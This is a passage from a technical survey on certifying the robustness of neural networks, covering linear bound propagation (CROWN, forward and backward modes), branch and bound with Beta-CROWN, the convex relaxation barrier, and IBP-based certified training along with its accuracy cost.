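Suppose the input $y$ of a ReLU lies in $[l, u]$. If $l \ge 0$, the output is $y$, and if $u \le 0$, the output is 0, so in both cases the function is linear on the interval. If $l < 0 < u$, the ReLU is called unstable. Its graph bends at 0, so two straight lines are needed to bound it, one from above and one from below.

The upper line joins the graph's two end points, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$:

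$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l).$$

The chord joining the ReLU's values at $l$ and $u$ is a valid upper bound because the ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the chord. It is also the tightest linear upper bound at every point of the interval, since any valid upper line must be at least 0 at $l$ and at least $u$ at $u$.

The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1:

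$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y) \ge \alpha y, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The lower line $\alpha y$ is at most $y$ when $y$ is positive and at most 0 when $y$ is negative. Its best slope depends on the input, unlike that of the upper line. A slope of 1 is exact for positive inputs but gives $l$ at the left end, where the true output is 0, while a slope of 0 is exact for negative inputs but gives 0 at the right end, where the true output is $u$.

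One way to choose $\alpha$ is to minimise the area between the lower line and the graph, which is $\tfrac12\alpha l^2 + \tfrac12(1-\alpha)u^2$. This is linear in $\alpha$, so its minimum is at $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, therefore set $\alpha = 1$ when $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. They call this the adaptive rule and their method CROWN. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always made the lower line parallel to the upper one, so $\alpha = u/(u-l)$.

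Letting the slope vary gave a moderate improvement. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest radius that each method could certify, averaged over 100 test images with a randomly chosen rival class. CROWN's radii were 26% larger than Fast-Lin's on a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, and 19 to 21% larger on a four-layer MNIST network, depending on the norm. The $\ell_\infty$ radius on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the larger radius is still less than half of one colour step (1/255).

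The same approach works for smooth activations. The sigmoid and tanh are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. On an interval to the right of zero, any tangent is an upper bound and the chord is a lower bound. On an interval to the left, the chord is the upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. If the interval contains zero, each bounding line starts from one end point and is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero, at a point that CROWN finds by binary search.

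### From a linear function to a number

A certificate needs a number, so the last step is to find the extreme value of a linear function over the perturbation set. The literature calls this concretization. For a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$, the answer has a closed form:

$$\max_{\|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon} \bigl(a^{\mathsf T} x + b\bigr) = a^{\mathsf T} x_0 + b + \epsilon\,\|a\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

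The minimum has a minus sign in front of $\epsilon$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the maximum is reached when each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its coefficient's sign, which adds $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients ($q = 1$). In the $\ell_1$ ball, it is reached by changing only the pixel with the largest absolute coefficient ($q = \infty$). The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual ($q = 2$).

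IBP takes absolute values at every layer, whereas this formula takes them once, after the coefficients have had a chance to cancel.

Other perturbation sets need only a different final step. Xu and colleagues give an example from text classification, where an attacker may replace at most $\delta$ words with synonyms. The number of allowed sentences grows exponentially with $\delta$, but a linear function is a sum of one contribution per word. Their procedure goes through the sentence from left to right and stores the lowest sum so far for each number of replacements used. The lowest stored value at the end is the exact minimum of the linear function.

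### Forward mode

Forward mode goes through the network in its normal direction and gives every neuron its own pair of linear bounds. For a layer with outputs $h$, it stores

$$\underline{M}x + \underline{m} \;\le\; h \;\le\; \overline{M}x + \overline{m}.$$

Each matrix $M$ has one row per neuron in the layer and one column per input value. At the input, both matrices are the identity. An affine layer $y = Wh + b$ changes the upper bound to

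$$\overline{M}' = W^+\overline{M} + W^-\underline{M}, \qquad \overline{m}' = W^+\overline{m} + W^-\underline{m} + b.$$

This is the IBP rule applied to rows of coefficients instead of single limits. At the next ReLU, forward mode concretizes the bounds on each $y_i$ to get $l_i$ and $u_i$, then draws the two lines. For an unstable neuron, it multiplies the upper row by $u_i/(u_i - l_i)$ and adjusts the constant, and multiplies the lower row by $\alpha_i$.

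In the small network with output $z$ that IBP could not certify, $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$ both lie in $[-2, 2]$, so the upper line for each ReLU is $y/2 + 1$. Adding the two gives

$$z \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The rival class therefore scores at most 3, below the IBP bound of 4, so the correct class, whose score is fixed at 3.5, must win. The linear bounds keep $x_2$ as a variable until the network adds the ReLUs together, so the $x_2$ terms cancel. The bound of 3 is still loose, because the rival's true maximum score is 2.

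### Backward mode

Backward mode starts from the quantity of interest and rewrites it in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only the input is left. At each stage it holds an inequality of the form

$$f(x) \le A h + d,$$

where $h$ contains the outputs of the current layer. The matrix $A$ has one row per network output and one column per neuron in that layer. It starts as the identity or, if the goal is a certificate, as one row per margin, which merges the margin with the last layer automatically.

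If $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$, the method replaces each $h_i$ by one of its two lines. A positive coefficient needs the upper line to keep the inequality valid, and a negative coefficient needs the lower one:

$$f(x) \le \bigl(A^+\overline{D} + A^-\underline{D}\bigr)\,y + A^+\overline{t} + d.$$

Here $\overline{D}$ and $\underline{D}$ are diagonal matrices of upper and lower slopes, and $\overline{t}$ contains the intercepts of the upper lines. Substituting $y = Wh' + b$ then changes the coefficients from $A$ to $AW$ and adds $Ab$ to the constant. A lower bound on $f$ requires a separate pass with the roles of the upper and lower lines swapped.

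For $z$, the coefficients start as $(1, 1)$. Both are positive, so the ReLU step turns them into $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and adds 2. The first layer then turns them into $(1, 0)$, which gives $x_1 + 2$, the same bound as the forward mode gives.

CROWN and DeepPoly both work in backward mode. Singh and colleagues formulated DeepPoly in terms of abstract interpretation. Early programs handled only particular kinds of networks, each with its own hand-written derivation. Xu and colleagues extended the forward and backward modes to arbitrary computational graphs in the auto_LiRPA library. The user supplies an ordinary PyTorch model, and the library derives the bounds much as automatic differentiation derives gradients.

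In a general graph, one node may feed several later ones, as at the skip connections of a residual network, so the backward pass has to add up the coefficients from all of them before it can move past the shared node. The algorithm therefore counts, for each node, how many later nodes have yet to send their coefficients, and places the node in a queue when the count reaches zero. When it processes a node, it replaces that node's term in the inequality with a valid bound in terms of the node's own inputs and sets the node's coefficient to zero. Xu and colleagues prove that the inequality holds after every step and that only the inputs have nonzero coefficients at the end. Network weights can also be treated as inputs, so the same algorithm covers perturbations to them.

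### Where the two modes differ

A second small example separates them. Let $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)$, with $y_1$ in $[-2, 2]$ as before, and let

$$w = \mathrm{ReLU}(h + 5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h + 4).$$

Since $h$ is never negative, both outer ReLUs are always active and $w$ always equals 1. IBP bounds $h + 5$ by $[5, 7]$ and $h + 4$ by $[4, 6]$, so it bounds $w$ by $[5 - 6,\; 7 - 4] = [-1, 3]$.

Forward mode with a lower slope of 0 has already enclosed $h$ between 0 and $y_1/2 + 1$ when it reaches the subtraction. The upper bound on $w$ combines the upper bound on the first term with the lower bound on the second:

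$$w \le \Bigl(\frac{y_1}{2} + 6\Bigr) - 4 = \frac{y_1}{2} + 2 \le 3.$$

The lower bound is $5 - (y_1/2 + 5) = -y_1/2 \ge -1$, so the interval is the same as IBP's. Other slopes help only partly, and the best interval forward mode can give is $[0, 2]$, with a slope of $\tfrac12$.

Backward mode starts at $w$. Both outer ReLUs are stable, so their lines are exact with slope 1, and the expression becomes $(h + 5) - (h + 4) = 1$. The coefficient of $h$ is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the unstable ReLU drops out before the method has to relax it. Forward mode relaxes $h$ first and then uses its upper bound in one place and its lower bound in another, although $h$ can have only one value at a time.

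Some methods fall between forward and backward mode. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) substitute backwards through at most $v$ layers, then insert linear bounds in $x$ stored earlier. With $v = 1$ this is close to forward mode, and they call it linear bound propagation (LBP). For $w$, going back one layer gives $[-1, 3]$ and going back two gives exactly 1.

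### Intermediate bounds and mixed modes

Backward mode needs lower and upper input bounds, $l$ and $u$, for every ReLU before it can choose a line. These intermediate bounds must be sound. If a ReLU's real input can exceed $u$, the chord falls below the ReLU for those inputs, and the upper bound may be false. Bounds that are too wide keep the proof valid but weaken it. At $y = 0$, the chord lies $u|l|/(u - l)$ above the true output, so doubling both limits doubles the gap. Wide bounds can also make a stable ReLU look unstable.

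The original CROWN algorithm computes intermediate bounds by running backward mode on each layer in turn, treating that layer's neurons as the network's outputs. This is precise but takes a lot of computation. Mixed modes compute the intermediate bounds with a simpler method and use backward mode only for the output. IBP+Backward uses interval bound propagation for the intermediate bounds, and its original version for feed-forward networks is called CROWN-IBP. Forward+Backward uses forward mode instead. Both are sound because any valid intermediate bounds $l$ and $u$ give valid bounding lines.

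CROWN-IBP loses no tightness in the first example, because IBP's intervals for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are already exact. In deeper networks the loss can be severe, as it was in the six-layer network that Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested.

Xu and colleagues showed how much the choice of mode can matter for text. They used ordinary training to teach a Transformer to classify the sentiment of sentences from SST-2, and its accuracy without perturbations was 82.0%. Its verified accuracy when an attacker may swap words for synonyms was as follows.

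| Bounds | Up to one word | Up to six words |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Forward mode | 60.6% | 35.0% |
| Forward+Backward | 65.0% | 38.7% |

Most of the gain comes from using linear functions, and the final backward pass adds about four percentage points. The improvement depends on the network, however. For an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) trained in the same way, all three methods verified less than 1% of the sentences.

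### When linear bounds are looser than intervals

Linear bounds are not always tighter than interval bounds. In the first example, both ReLUs have $u = |l|$, so the adaptive rule sets the lower slope to 1. The lower bound on $z$ is then $y_1 + y_2 = 2x_1$, which can be as low as $-2$, while IBP correctly gives 0. The certificate in that example uses only the upper bound, but in a deeper network a loose lower bound in one layer can loosen both bounds in the next.

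Lyu and colleagues found this effect in a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP for $\epsilon = 8.8/255$ and tested at $8/255$. They compared the adaptive rule with what they call the tight strategy, which gives every unstable ReLU a lower slope of 0.

| Method | Verified error, adaptive slopes | Verified error, lower slope 0 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 70.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | 70.01% |
| LBP | 100% | 70.05% |
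| LBP, then backward mode for the output | 99.99% | 69.98% |

With adaptive slopes, LBP's average lower limit on the margins was about $-246{,}000$, compared with 2.1 for IBP on the same network and images. The slope matters because IBP is a special case of linear bounds with both lines flat, at heights $\mathrm{ReLU}(l)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. A lower slope of 0 reproduces IBP's lower line exactly, and the chord is never above IBP's upper line. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with a lower slope of 0 and the chord as the upper line, LBP and CROWN-IBP are each at least as tight as IBP, LBP followed by a backward pass is at least as tight as either of them, and full CROWN is at least as tight as all the others.

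Even with the safer slope, the improvement over IBP was only about 0.1 percentage points. Most neurons in the IBP-trained network were dead, meaning their inputs stayed at or below zero over the whole perturbation set. Every method uses the same line for a dead neuron. In a normally trained network, more than 95% of the neurons were unstable, and linear bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP. On such networks the adaptive rule usually beat the fixed slope of 0. Both rules give sound limits, so a verifier can compute both and keep the better one, or it can search for slopes that suit the network and image.

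### Tuning the slopes

α-CROWN treats each lower slope as a free parameter. It computes the bound, differentiates it with respect to the slopes, adjusts them slightly to tighten the bound, and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the search can stop at any point and still return a sound bound, though it may be loose. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this gradient-based tightening and used the resulting bounds inside a complete verifier, with speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time.

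For $z$ in the first example, using the same slope $\alpha$ for both ReLUs gives the lower bound $2\alpha x_1 \ge -2\alpha$. The search reduces $\alpha$ from 1 to 0, which raises the bound to 0, the exact minimum. Both ReLUs have positive coefficients in $z$, so the upper bound uses only the chords. These have no free parameter, so the search cannot lower the upper bound of 3.

In a deep network, the search can also include the intermediate bounds. Changing a slope in an early layer can narrow the input range of a later ReLU, which lowers that ReLU's chord. The best slopes also depend on the property being verified, since the same neuron may raise one rival class's score and lower another's.

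### Branch and bound

Branch and bound lowers the limit of 3 by combining linear bounds with the case splitting that complete verifiers use. It picks an unstable ReLU and bounds the active and inactive cases separately, without relaxing that ReLU. If the bound for a case proves the property, that case is finished; otherwise the method splits another ReLU. The process is complete if the bounds for each case take the split conditions into account.

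Suppose the verifier first splits on $y_1$.

- If $y_1 < 0$, then $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2) \le y_2/2 + 1$, which is at most 2.
- If $y_1 \ge 0$, then $z \le y_1 + y_2/2 + 1 = (3x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1$, which is still at most 3.

The second case needs another split. If $y_2 \ge 0$, then $z = 2x_1$, and if $y_2 < 0$, then $z = x_1 + x_2$. Both are at most 2, so the three finished cases give the exact maximum. Because the number of cases can grow exponentially, the order of the splits matters. Common heuristics estimate how much each candidate split would improve the bound and choose the one with the largest estimated improvement.

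Changing the lines was enough in this example, but in general a bounding method should also use the fact that each case covers only part of the perturbation set. Suppose the output also contained the term $x_1$, and consider the inputs for which $y_1 < 0$ and $y_2 < 0$. Adding the two conditions gives $2x_1 < 0$, so $x_1$ is negative. Ordinary backward mode ignores these conditions and concretizes $x_1$ over the whole square, so its upper bound on $x_1$ is 1.

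Linear programming solvers can include such conditions directly, but they are slow and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the conditions into the backward pass using Lagrange multipliers. Let $s_j$ be $+1$ if the case requires ReLU $j$ to be active and $-1$ if it requires it to be inactive, so that $s_j y_j \ge 0$ throughout the case. Adding a non-negative multiple of $s_j y_j$ can only raise an upper bound there, so for every choice of $\beta_j \ge 0$,

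$$\max_{\substack{x \in \mathcal{X} \\ s_j y_j \ge 0}} g(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \Bigl[\,g(x) + \sum_j \beta_j s_j y_j(x)\Bigr].$$

For the term $x_1$, choosing $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \tfrac12$ gives

$$x_1 - \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) = 0,$$

which is the best possible limit. In a deep network $y_j$ is not a linear function of the input, but this causes no difficulty. When the backward pass reaches the layer that contains $y_j$, it adds $\beta_j s_j$ to that neuron's coefficient and continues as usual. The multipliers are then tuned by gradient steps together with the slopes, and every non-negative value is sound.

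The multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. If one split requires $y_1 \ge 0$ and another requires $-y_1 - 0.5 \ge 0$, then giving both conditions the same multiplier $\beta$ adds $-0.5\beta$ to the upper bound. As $\beta$ grows, the bound falls without limit, so the verifier can rule out the case. Without multipliers, bound propagation misses many of these contradictions and wastes time on further splits.

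Wang and colleagues report that this made branch and bound up to three orders of magnitude faster than versions that use linear programming. They combined it with slope tuning in a tool called α,β-CROWN, which won the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin list it as the winner of every edition up to 2024. If the search stops early, the worst bound among the remaining cases is a sound bound for the whole set, and it is often tighter than the bounds from more elaborate relaxations without splitting.

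### The convex relaxation barrier

Bounding an unstable ReLU with one line above and one below encloses a larger region than necessary. The smallest convex region containing its graph on $[l, u]$ is a triangle, bounded above by the chord and below by $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) \ge y$. With a triangle at every unstable ReLU, finding the worst margin becomes a linear program. This gives the tightest result possible for any convex relaxation that treats neurons one at a time and uses only each neuron's input range.

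In the first example, the triangle relaxation does not tighten the bound. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, both ReLUs receive an input of 1, and both triangles allow an output of 1.5. The linear program therefore also returns 3, although the network's actual output at that point is 2.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that the fast linear methods of the time all approximated the same family of convex problems, so none could beat the best member of that family. Other researchers had worked with dual problems, in which each violated constraint carries a weighted penalty and the weights are chosen to give the best bound. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU and most other common activations, applying this approach directly to the original, non-convex network gives exactly the same value as the best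 neuron-by-neuron relaxation.

Salman and colleagues then measured how much existing methods could improve before reaching this barrier. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the linear programs exactly, including those for the intermediate bounds, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those from Wong and Kolter's much simpler method. The smallest perturbation that PGD found was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius. Some of this gap could come from weak attacks, since PGD gives only an upper limit on the true radius. But they also compared the bounds on the share of images open to attack with exact answers from an integer programming solver, where these were available, and the linear programs did not close that gap much either.

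The barrier applies to a single relaxation with no splits, so branch and bound can pass it, as the example shows. Slope tuning alone cannot, because any choice of slopes still bounds each neuron separately. β-CROWN, from Wang and colleagues, gets better bounds than typical linear programming verifiers, but those verifiers keep their intermediate bounds fixed, while β-CROWN improves its own during the search.

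### Relaxing neurons together

A multi-neuron constraint limits several activations jointly. In the first example, $y_1$ and $y_2$ cannot both be large because $|y_1| + |y_2| \le 2$ everywhere in the square. It follows that

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2) \le 2,$$

and adding this one inequality to the linear program reduces its answer from 3 to the true maximum. The difficulty in a real network is to find useful groups among thousands of neurons and to derive valid constraints for them. Xu and colleagues note that multi-neuron methods typically need far more computation than ordinary linear bounds.

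Joint constraints are not the only way past the barrier. A relaxation can still treat one neuron at a time if it uses the ranges of that neuron's separate inputs and not just the range of their weighted sum. Since $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \le 1 + x_2, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2.$$

Adding the two gives $z \le 2$, again the exact maximum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a stronger single-neuron relaxation of this kind. On networks from a standard verification collection, its fast propagation algorithm verified more than any algorithm restricted to triangles could.

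Cutting planes are additional linear constraints that remove part of the relaxed region without removing any counterexamples. Branch and bound can supply them. Suppose it has proved the property for all inputs that make ReLU 3 active and ReLU 7 inactive. No counterexample can then have that combination. If $s_3$ and $s_7$ are 1 for active and 0 for inactive, this gives the constraint $s_3 \le s_7$, which the verifier can impose in every other case, even where it has split neither neuron. BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN, derives constraints from the search tree in this way. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say it gives tighter bounds at the start of the search and needs fewer levels of splitting.

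### Skipping steps in the search

Recent work has also reduced the number of bounds a search must compute. Standard branch and bound computes a new bound after every split. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that the lower limit on the margin usually rises with each split along a path, so the cases normally change from unproved to proved at a single point. Their tool, BMiner, searches for that point directly. One version splits exponentially growing groups of ReLUs at once, then uses binary search to find the earliest proved case. The other estimates how quickly the limit is rising and jumps to where it should cross zero.

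BMiner then adds all the sibling cases it skipped to its queue, so every part of the perturbation set still needs a proof. Soundness therefore does not depend on the bounds rising steadily. They sometimes fall in α,β-CROWN, because it re-optimizes the slopes for each case and may find worse ones. In the tests, the share of paths without such a drop ranged from 72.3% to 98.8% across networks.

Ren and colleagues ran 500 problems on five small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Compared with α,β-CROWN, the estimating version reduced the average time by 17.0 to 29.2%, depending on the network, and the version with growing groups reduced it by about 4%. In the worst case, the estimating version was 16.7% slower because it jumped too far and had to go back.

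The gain in solved problems was smaller. Across the five networks, α,β-CROWN proved 364 properties and refuted 7, while the estimating version of BMiner proved 373 and refuted 12. BMiner left 115 problems undecided. At least some of these had counterexamples, since Oliva, a competing tool that directs its search towards violations, refuted 44 properties in the same tests, although it proved only 284.

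## Why do interval bounds need networks trained for them, and what accuracy does that cost?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) fails on ordinarily trained networks partly because small perturbations often make these networks misclassify an image, and no verifier can certify an image that has such a counterexample. When Gowal and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in the usual way, PGD attacks raised its error to 87.24% at a radius of 2/255 and to 100% at 8/255.

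Adversarial training removes many of the counterexamples, but verification still fails. It lowered the PGD error at 2/255 to 42.01%, so up to 58% of the images might have been robust, but the exact solver could not prove a useful bound on the error. IBP is even less likely to prove one, because its intervals were about 1,000 times too wide in the adversarially trained network that Mao and colleagues measured.

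More computation during verification does little to make up for a lack of certified training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gave a branch-and-bound verifier up to ten minutes per image for the first 500 test images of each dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it certified 1.2% of images for an adversarially trained network and 64.4% for a network of essentially the same architecture that had certified training. At 8/255, the figures were 0% and 35.8%. At 1/255, they were 0% and 5.6% on ImageNet scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels, and 17.4% and 32.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs of the same size in 200 classes.

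### A loss made from interval bounds

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for scores $z$ and correct class $y$ is

$$\ell(z, y) = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,z_i - z_y}\Bigr).$$

It falls when the correct score rises and grows when a rival's score rises. If we insert the worst-case logits $\hat z_K(\epsilon)$ from IBP, the result is at least as large as the loss on any image in the perturbation set. Gowal and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the ordinary and the worst-case loss:

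$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z_K, y) + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell(\hat z_K(\epsilon), y).$$

If the second term is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, IBP certifies the image, because the exponentials add up to less than 1 and so every worst-case margin must be positive. Suppose there are two classes, the margin on the unperturbed image is 2, and IBP can guarantee only that it stays above $-3$. The ordinary loss is 0.13 and the worst-case loss is 3.05. With $\kappa = 1/2$, nearly all of the total loss comes from the width of the interval, so gradient descent mainly narrows it.

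Training fails if it uses the full radius from the start. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.4$, every network that Gowal and colleagues trained without gradually raising $\epsilon$ reached at most 11.35% accuracy. That is the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so a network could reach it by predicting "one" for every image. An untrained network's intervals are so wide that the easiest way to shrink them is probably to give the same output for every input.

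The remedy is to change both parameters gradually during training. On CIFAR-10, the first 5,000 of 100,000 steps were ordinary training, with $\epsilon$ at 0 and $\kappa$ at 1. Over the next 50,000, $\epsilon$ rose linearly to its final value while $\kappa$ fell to either 0.5 or 0, whichever gave the better result. The final training radius was 10% larger than the test radius because the extra margin helped the networks generalise. On MNIST, the best network tested at $\epsilon = 0.3$ had been trained at $\epsilon = 0.4$.

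Merging the last layer with the margin and using cross-entropy instead of a separate penalty for each rival class also helped. Together, these two smaller choices lowered the verified error of a small MNIST network by 5.15 percentage points at $\epsilon = 0.4$. Larger networks gained less, apparently because they could adapt to looser bounds.

### How tight the bounds became

Gowal and colleagues measured how much IBP still missed after such training by comparing its verified error with that of an exact solver on the same networks.

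| Dataset and radius | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, interval bounds, the crudest available, certified nearly as many images as the solver did. The difference was much larger at 2/255, almost six percentage points. A smaller radius makes the intervals narrower, so the loss probably does less to make the network easy to bound.

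To reach the verified error of 68.44%, Gowal and colleagues went through the CIFAR-10 training images 3,200 times in batches of 1,600, on 32 Google TPU cores. Their own shorter run, with 350 passes and batches of 50, reached only 71.70%, and the IBP-trained network that Lyu and colleagues tested had a verified error of 70.10%. The 68.44% was therefore hard to match for a few years, until better ways of starting the training made it easy to beat.

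Networks trained with IBP to be certifiable were less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 83.34% accuracy, while IBP training gave 70.16% at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 49.49% at 8/255. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave 79.67%.

### What IBP training does to the weights

A network with a single affine layer shows where the cost arises. If its margin is $w^{\mathsf T}x + b$, the worst margin in the $\ell_\infty$ ball is

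$$w^{\mathsf T}x_0 + b - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Each weight lowers the worst margin by $\epsilon$ times its absolute value. This resembles $\ell_1$ regularisation, a penalty that drives many weights to zero, except that its effect on training fades once the worst margin is well above zero. In a deep network, IBP subtracts a similar term based on the product of all the absolute weight matrices, so a weight's effect also depends on the sizes of the weights before and after it.

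Training on IBP bounds also discourages cancellation between layers. Suppose an input of a linear network reaches an output along two paths with weight products of $1$ and $-0.8$. The output changes by 0.2 for each unit of input, but IBP adds the absolute values and allows for a change of 1.8. A single path with a weight product of 0.2 would compute the same function with an interval nine times narrower. Training therefore favours the second network and moves towards the restrictive sign patterns for which IBP bounds are exact. Mao and colleagues regard this as an explanation for the loss of accuracy.

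Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of networks trained with IBP were extremely sparse, and concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity. The dead neurons in the network that Lyu and colleagues studied also narrow the intervals, because they always output zero. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites Mao and colleagues' finding that training methods based on IBP make its bounds tighter, while other methods do not.

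Widening a randomly initialised network loosens its bounds, but IBP training can tighten them again. Mao and colleagues found that this tightening works better in wide networks, which also have more capacity left after the training removes much of it. Gowal and colleagues also needed a larger network to get competitive results at a perturbation radius of 2/255.

Depth is harder to exploit because the looseness of the bounds compounds from layer to layer. Most recent comparisons still use a seven-layer convolutional network called CNN-7. When De Palma replaced it with an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, standard accuracy fell from 81.55% to 74.01%. Under purely adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, the residual network did better than CNN-7, at 50.90% against 47.18%. These results are consistent with looseness compounding with depth, but the comparison is rough because the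 residual networks had less tuning.

### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

If loose bounds restrict the weights so severely, training on tighter ones should help. Zhang and colleagues' training method, CROWN-IBP, computes the worst-case loss from its mixed-mode bounds. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes a second schedule that the method needs, in which a weight $\beta$ gradually shifts the loss from the linear bounds to plain IBP while $\epsilon$ rises. The tighter bounds therefore help at the beginning, when interval bounds are loosest.

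The benefit disappeared once IBP training improved. In CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that implements many certified training methods in one library, the network trained with CROWN-IBP had a verified accuracy of 53.97% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached 32.59% and IBP reached 35.28%. A relaxation that gives better bounds on a fixed network can produce a network that is harder to certify, which is known as the paradox of certified training.

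Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two properties of the training loss, its continuity and its sensitivity to small changes in the weights. CROWN's adaptive rule can make the loss discontinuous. Suppose an unstable ReLU has a lower input limit of $-2$ and an upper limit slightly below 2. The rule sets the lower slope to 0, so the ReLU's lower bound is 0. If a training step moves the upper limit slightly above 2, the slope changes to 1 and the lower bound becomes the ReLU's input, which can be as low as $-2$. Over the same step, IBP's interval might change only from $[0, 1.99]$ to $[0, 2.01]$. The gradient describes the loss on only one side of the jump, so it does not account for the jump itself.

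Sensitivity can remain a problem even without a jump. In a full backward method, the slope of each upper line, $u/(u-l)$, depends on similar ratios in earlier layers, so a change to one early weight can affect the final bound in a complicated way. IBP uses only sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs, which makes its loss easier to minimise even though its bounds are looser.

Some researchers have tried to repair the optimisation. Fixing the lower slope at 0, as in the tight strategy of Lyu and colleagues, removes the jump and still gives bounds at least as tight as IBP's. Balauca and colleagues (2025) smooth the loss by averaging it over random Gaussian changes to the weights:

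$$\tilde L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)}\bigl[L(\theta + \delta)\bigr].$$

The average is differentiable even where $L$ is discontinuous, so gradient descent can use tight relaxations, although estimating it takes extra evaluations. De Palma cites this approach alongside work showing that tighter relaxations allow more expressive networks. If optimisation is the only obstacle, tight relaxations could eventually give better results than IBP.

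The paradox also has exceptions. On Tiny ImageNet, CROWN-IBP beat IBP in the same benchmark on both standard accuracy (28.44% against 26.77%) and verified accuracy (22.14% against 19.82%). Gowal and colleagues had also found that the linear bounds of Wong and colleagues did better than IBP on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, though not at 8/255. The perturbation radius seems to matter at least as much as the tightness of the bounds.

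### A better start for IBP

Shi and colleagues (2021) kept IBP but changed how training begins. With $n$ inputs and random weights of standard deviation $\sigma$, an affine layer multiplies the radius by about $n\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. A common initialisation sets $\sigma = \sqrt{2/n}$, so the factor is $2\sqrt{n/\pi}$, or about 25 for a layer with 500 inputs. To keep the radius from growing with every layer, $\sigma$ must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

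Shi and colleagues controlled this growth with a new initialisation. Its smaller weights don't change how tight the bounds are, but they keep the worst-case loss from dominating early training. They also added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, and a penalty that keeps the intervals stable while $\epsilon$ is rising. The resulting networks reached a verified accuracy of 34.97% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. De Palma uses the same techniques and trains for 260 passes through the data at this radius, about a twelfth of the number Gowal and colleagues needed.

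### Putting less IBP into the loss

Because IBP regularises too strongly, more recent methods reduce its influence. SABR, by Müller and colleagues (2023), applies it to only a small part of the perturbation set. An attack first finds a damaging image $x_{\text{adv}}$. The method then places a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ as close to that image as possible without leaving the perturbation set, and computes the worst-case loss over this box alone. For CIFAR-10, De Palma used $\lambda = 0.01$ at $\epsilon = 2/255$ and $\lambda = 0.7$ at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

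The result is no longer an upper limit on the loss over the whole perturbation set. The certificates are still valid, because a separate verifier checks the full set after training. But IBP alone may prove little about the finished network, so these methods rely on branch and bound.

De Palma and colleagues (2024) generalised the approach under the name of expressive losses. A parameter $\alpha$ moves the loss continuously from purely adversarial training at $\alpha = 0$ to pure IBP training at $\alpha = 1$. The simplest version, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

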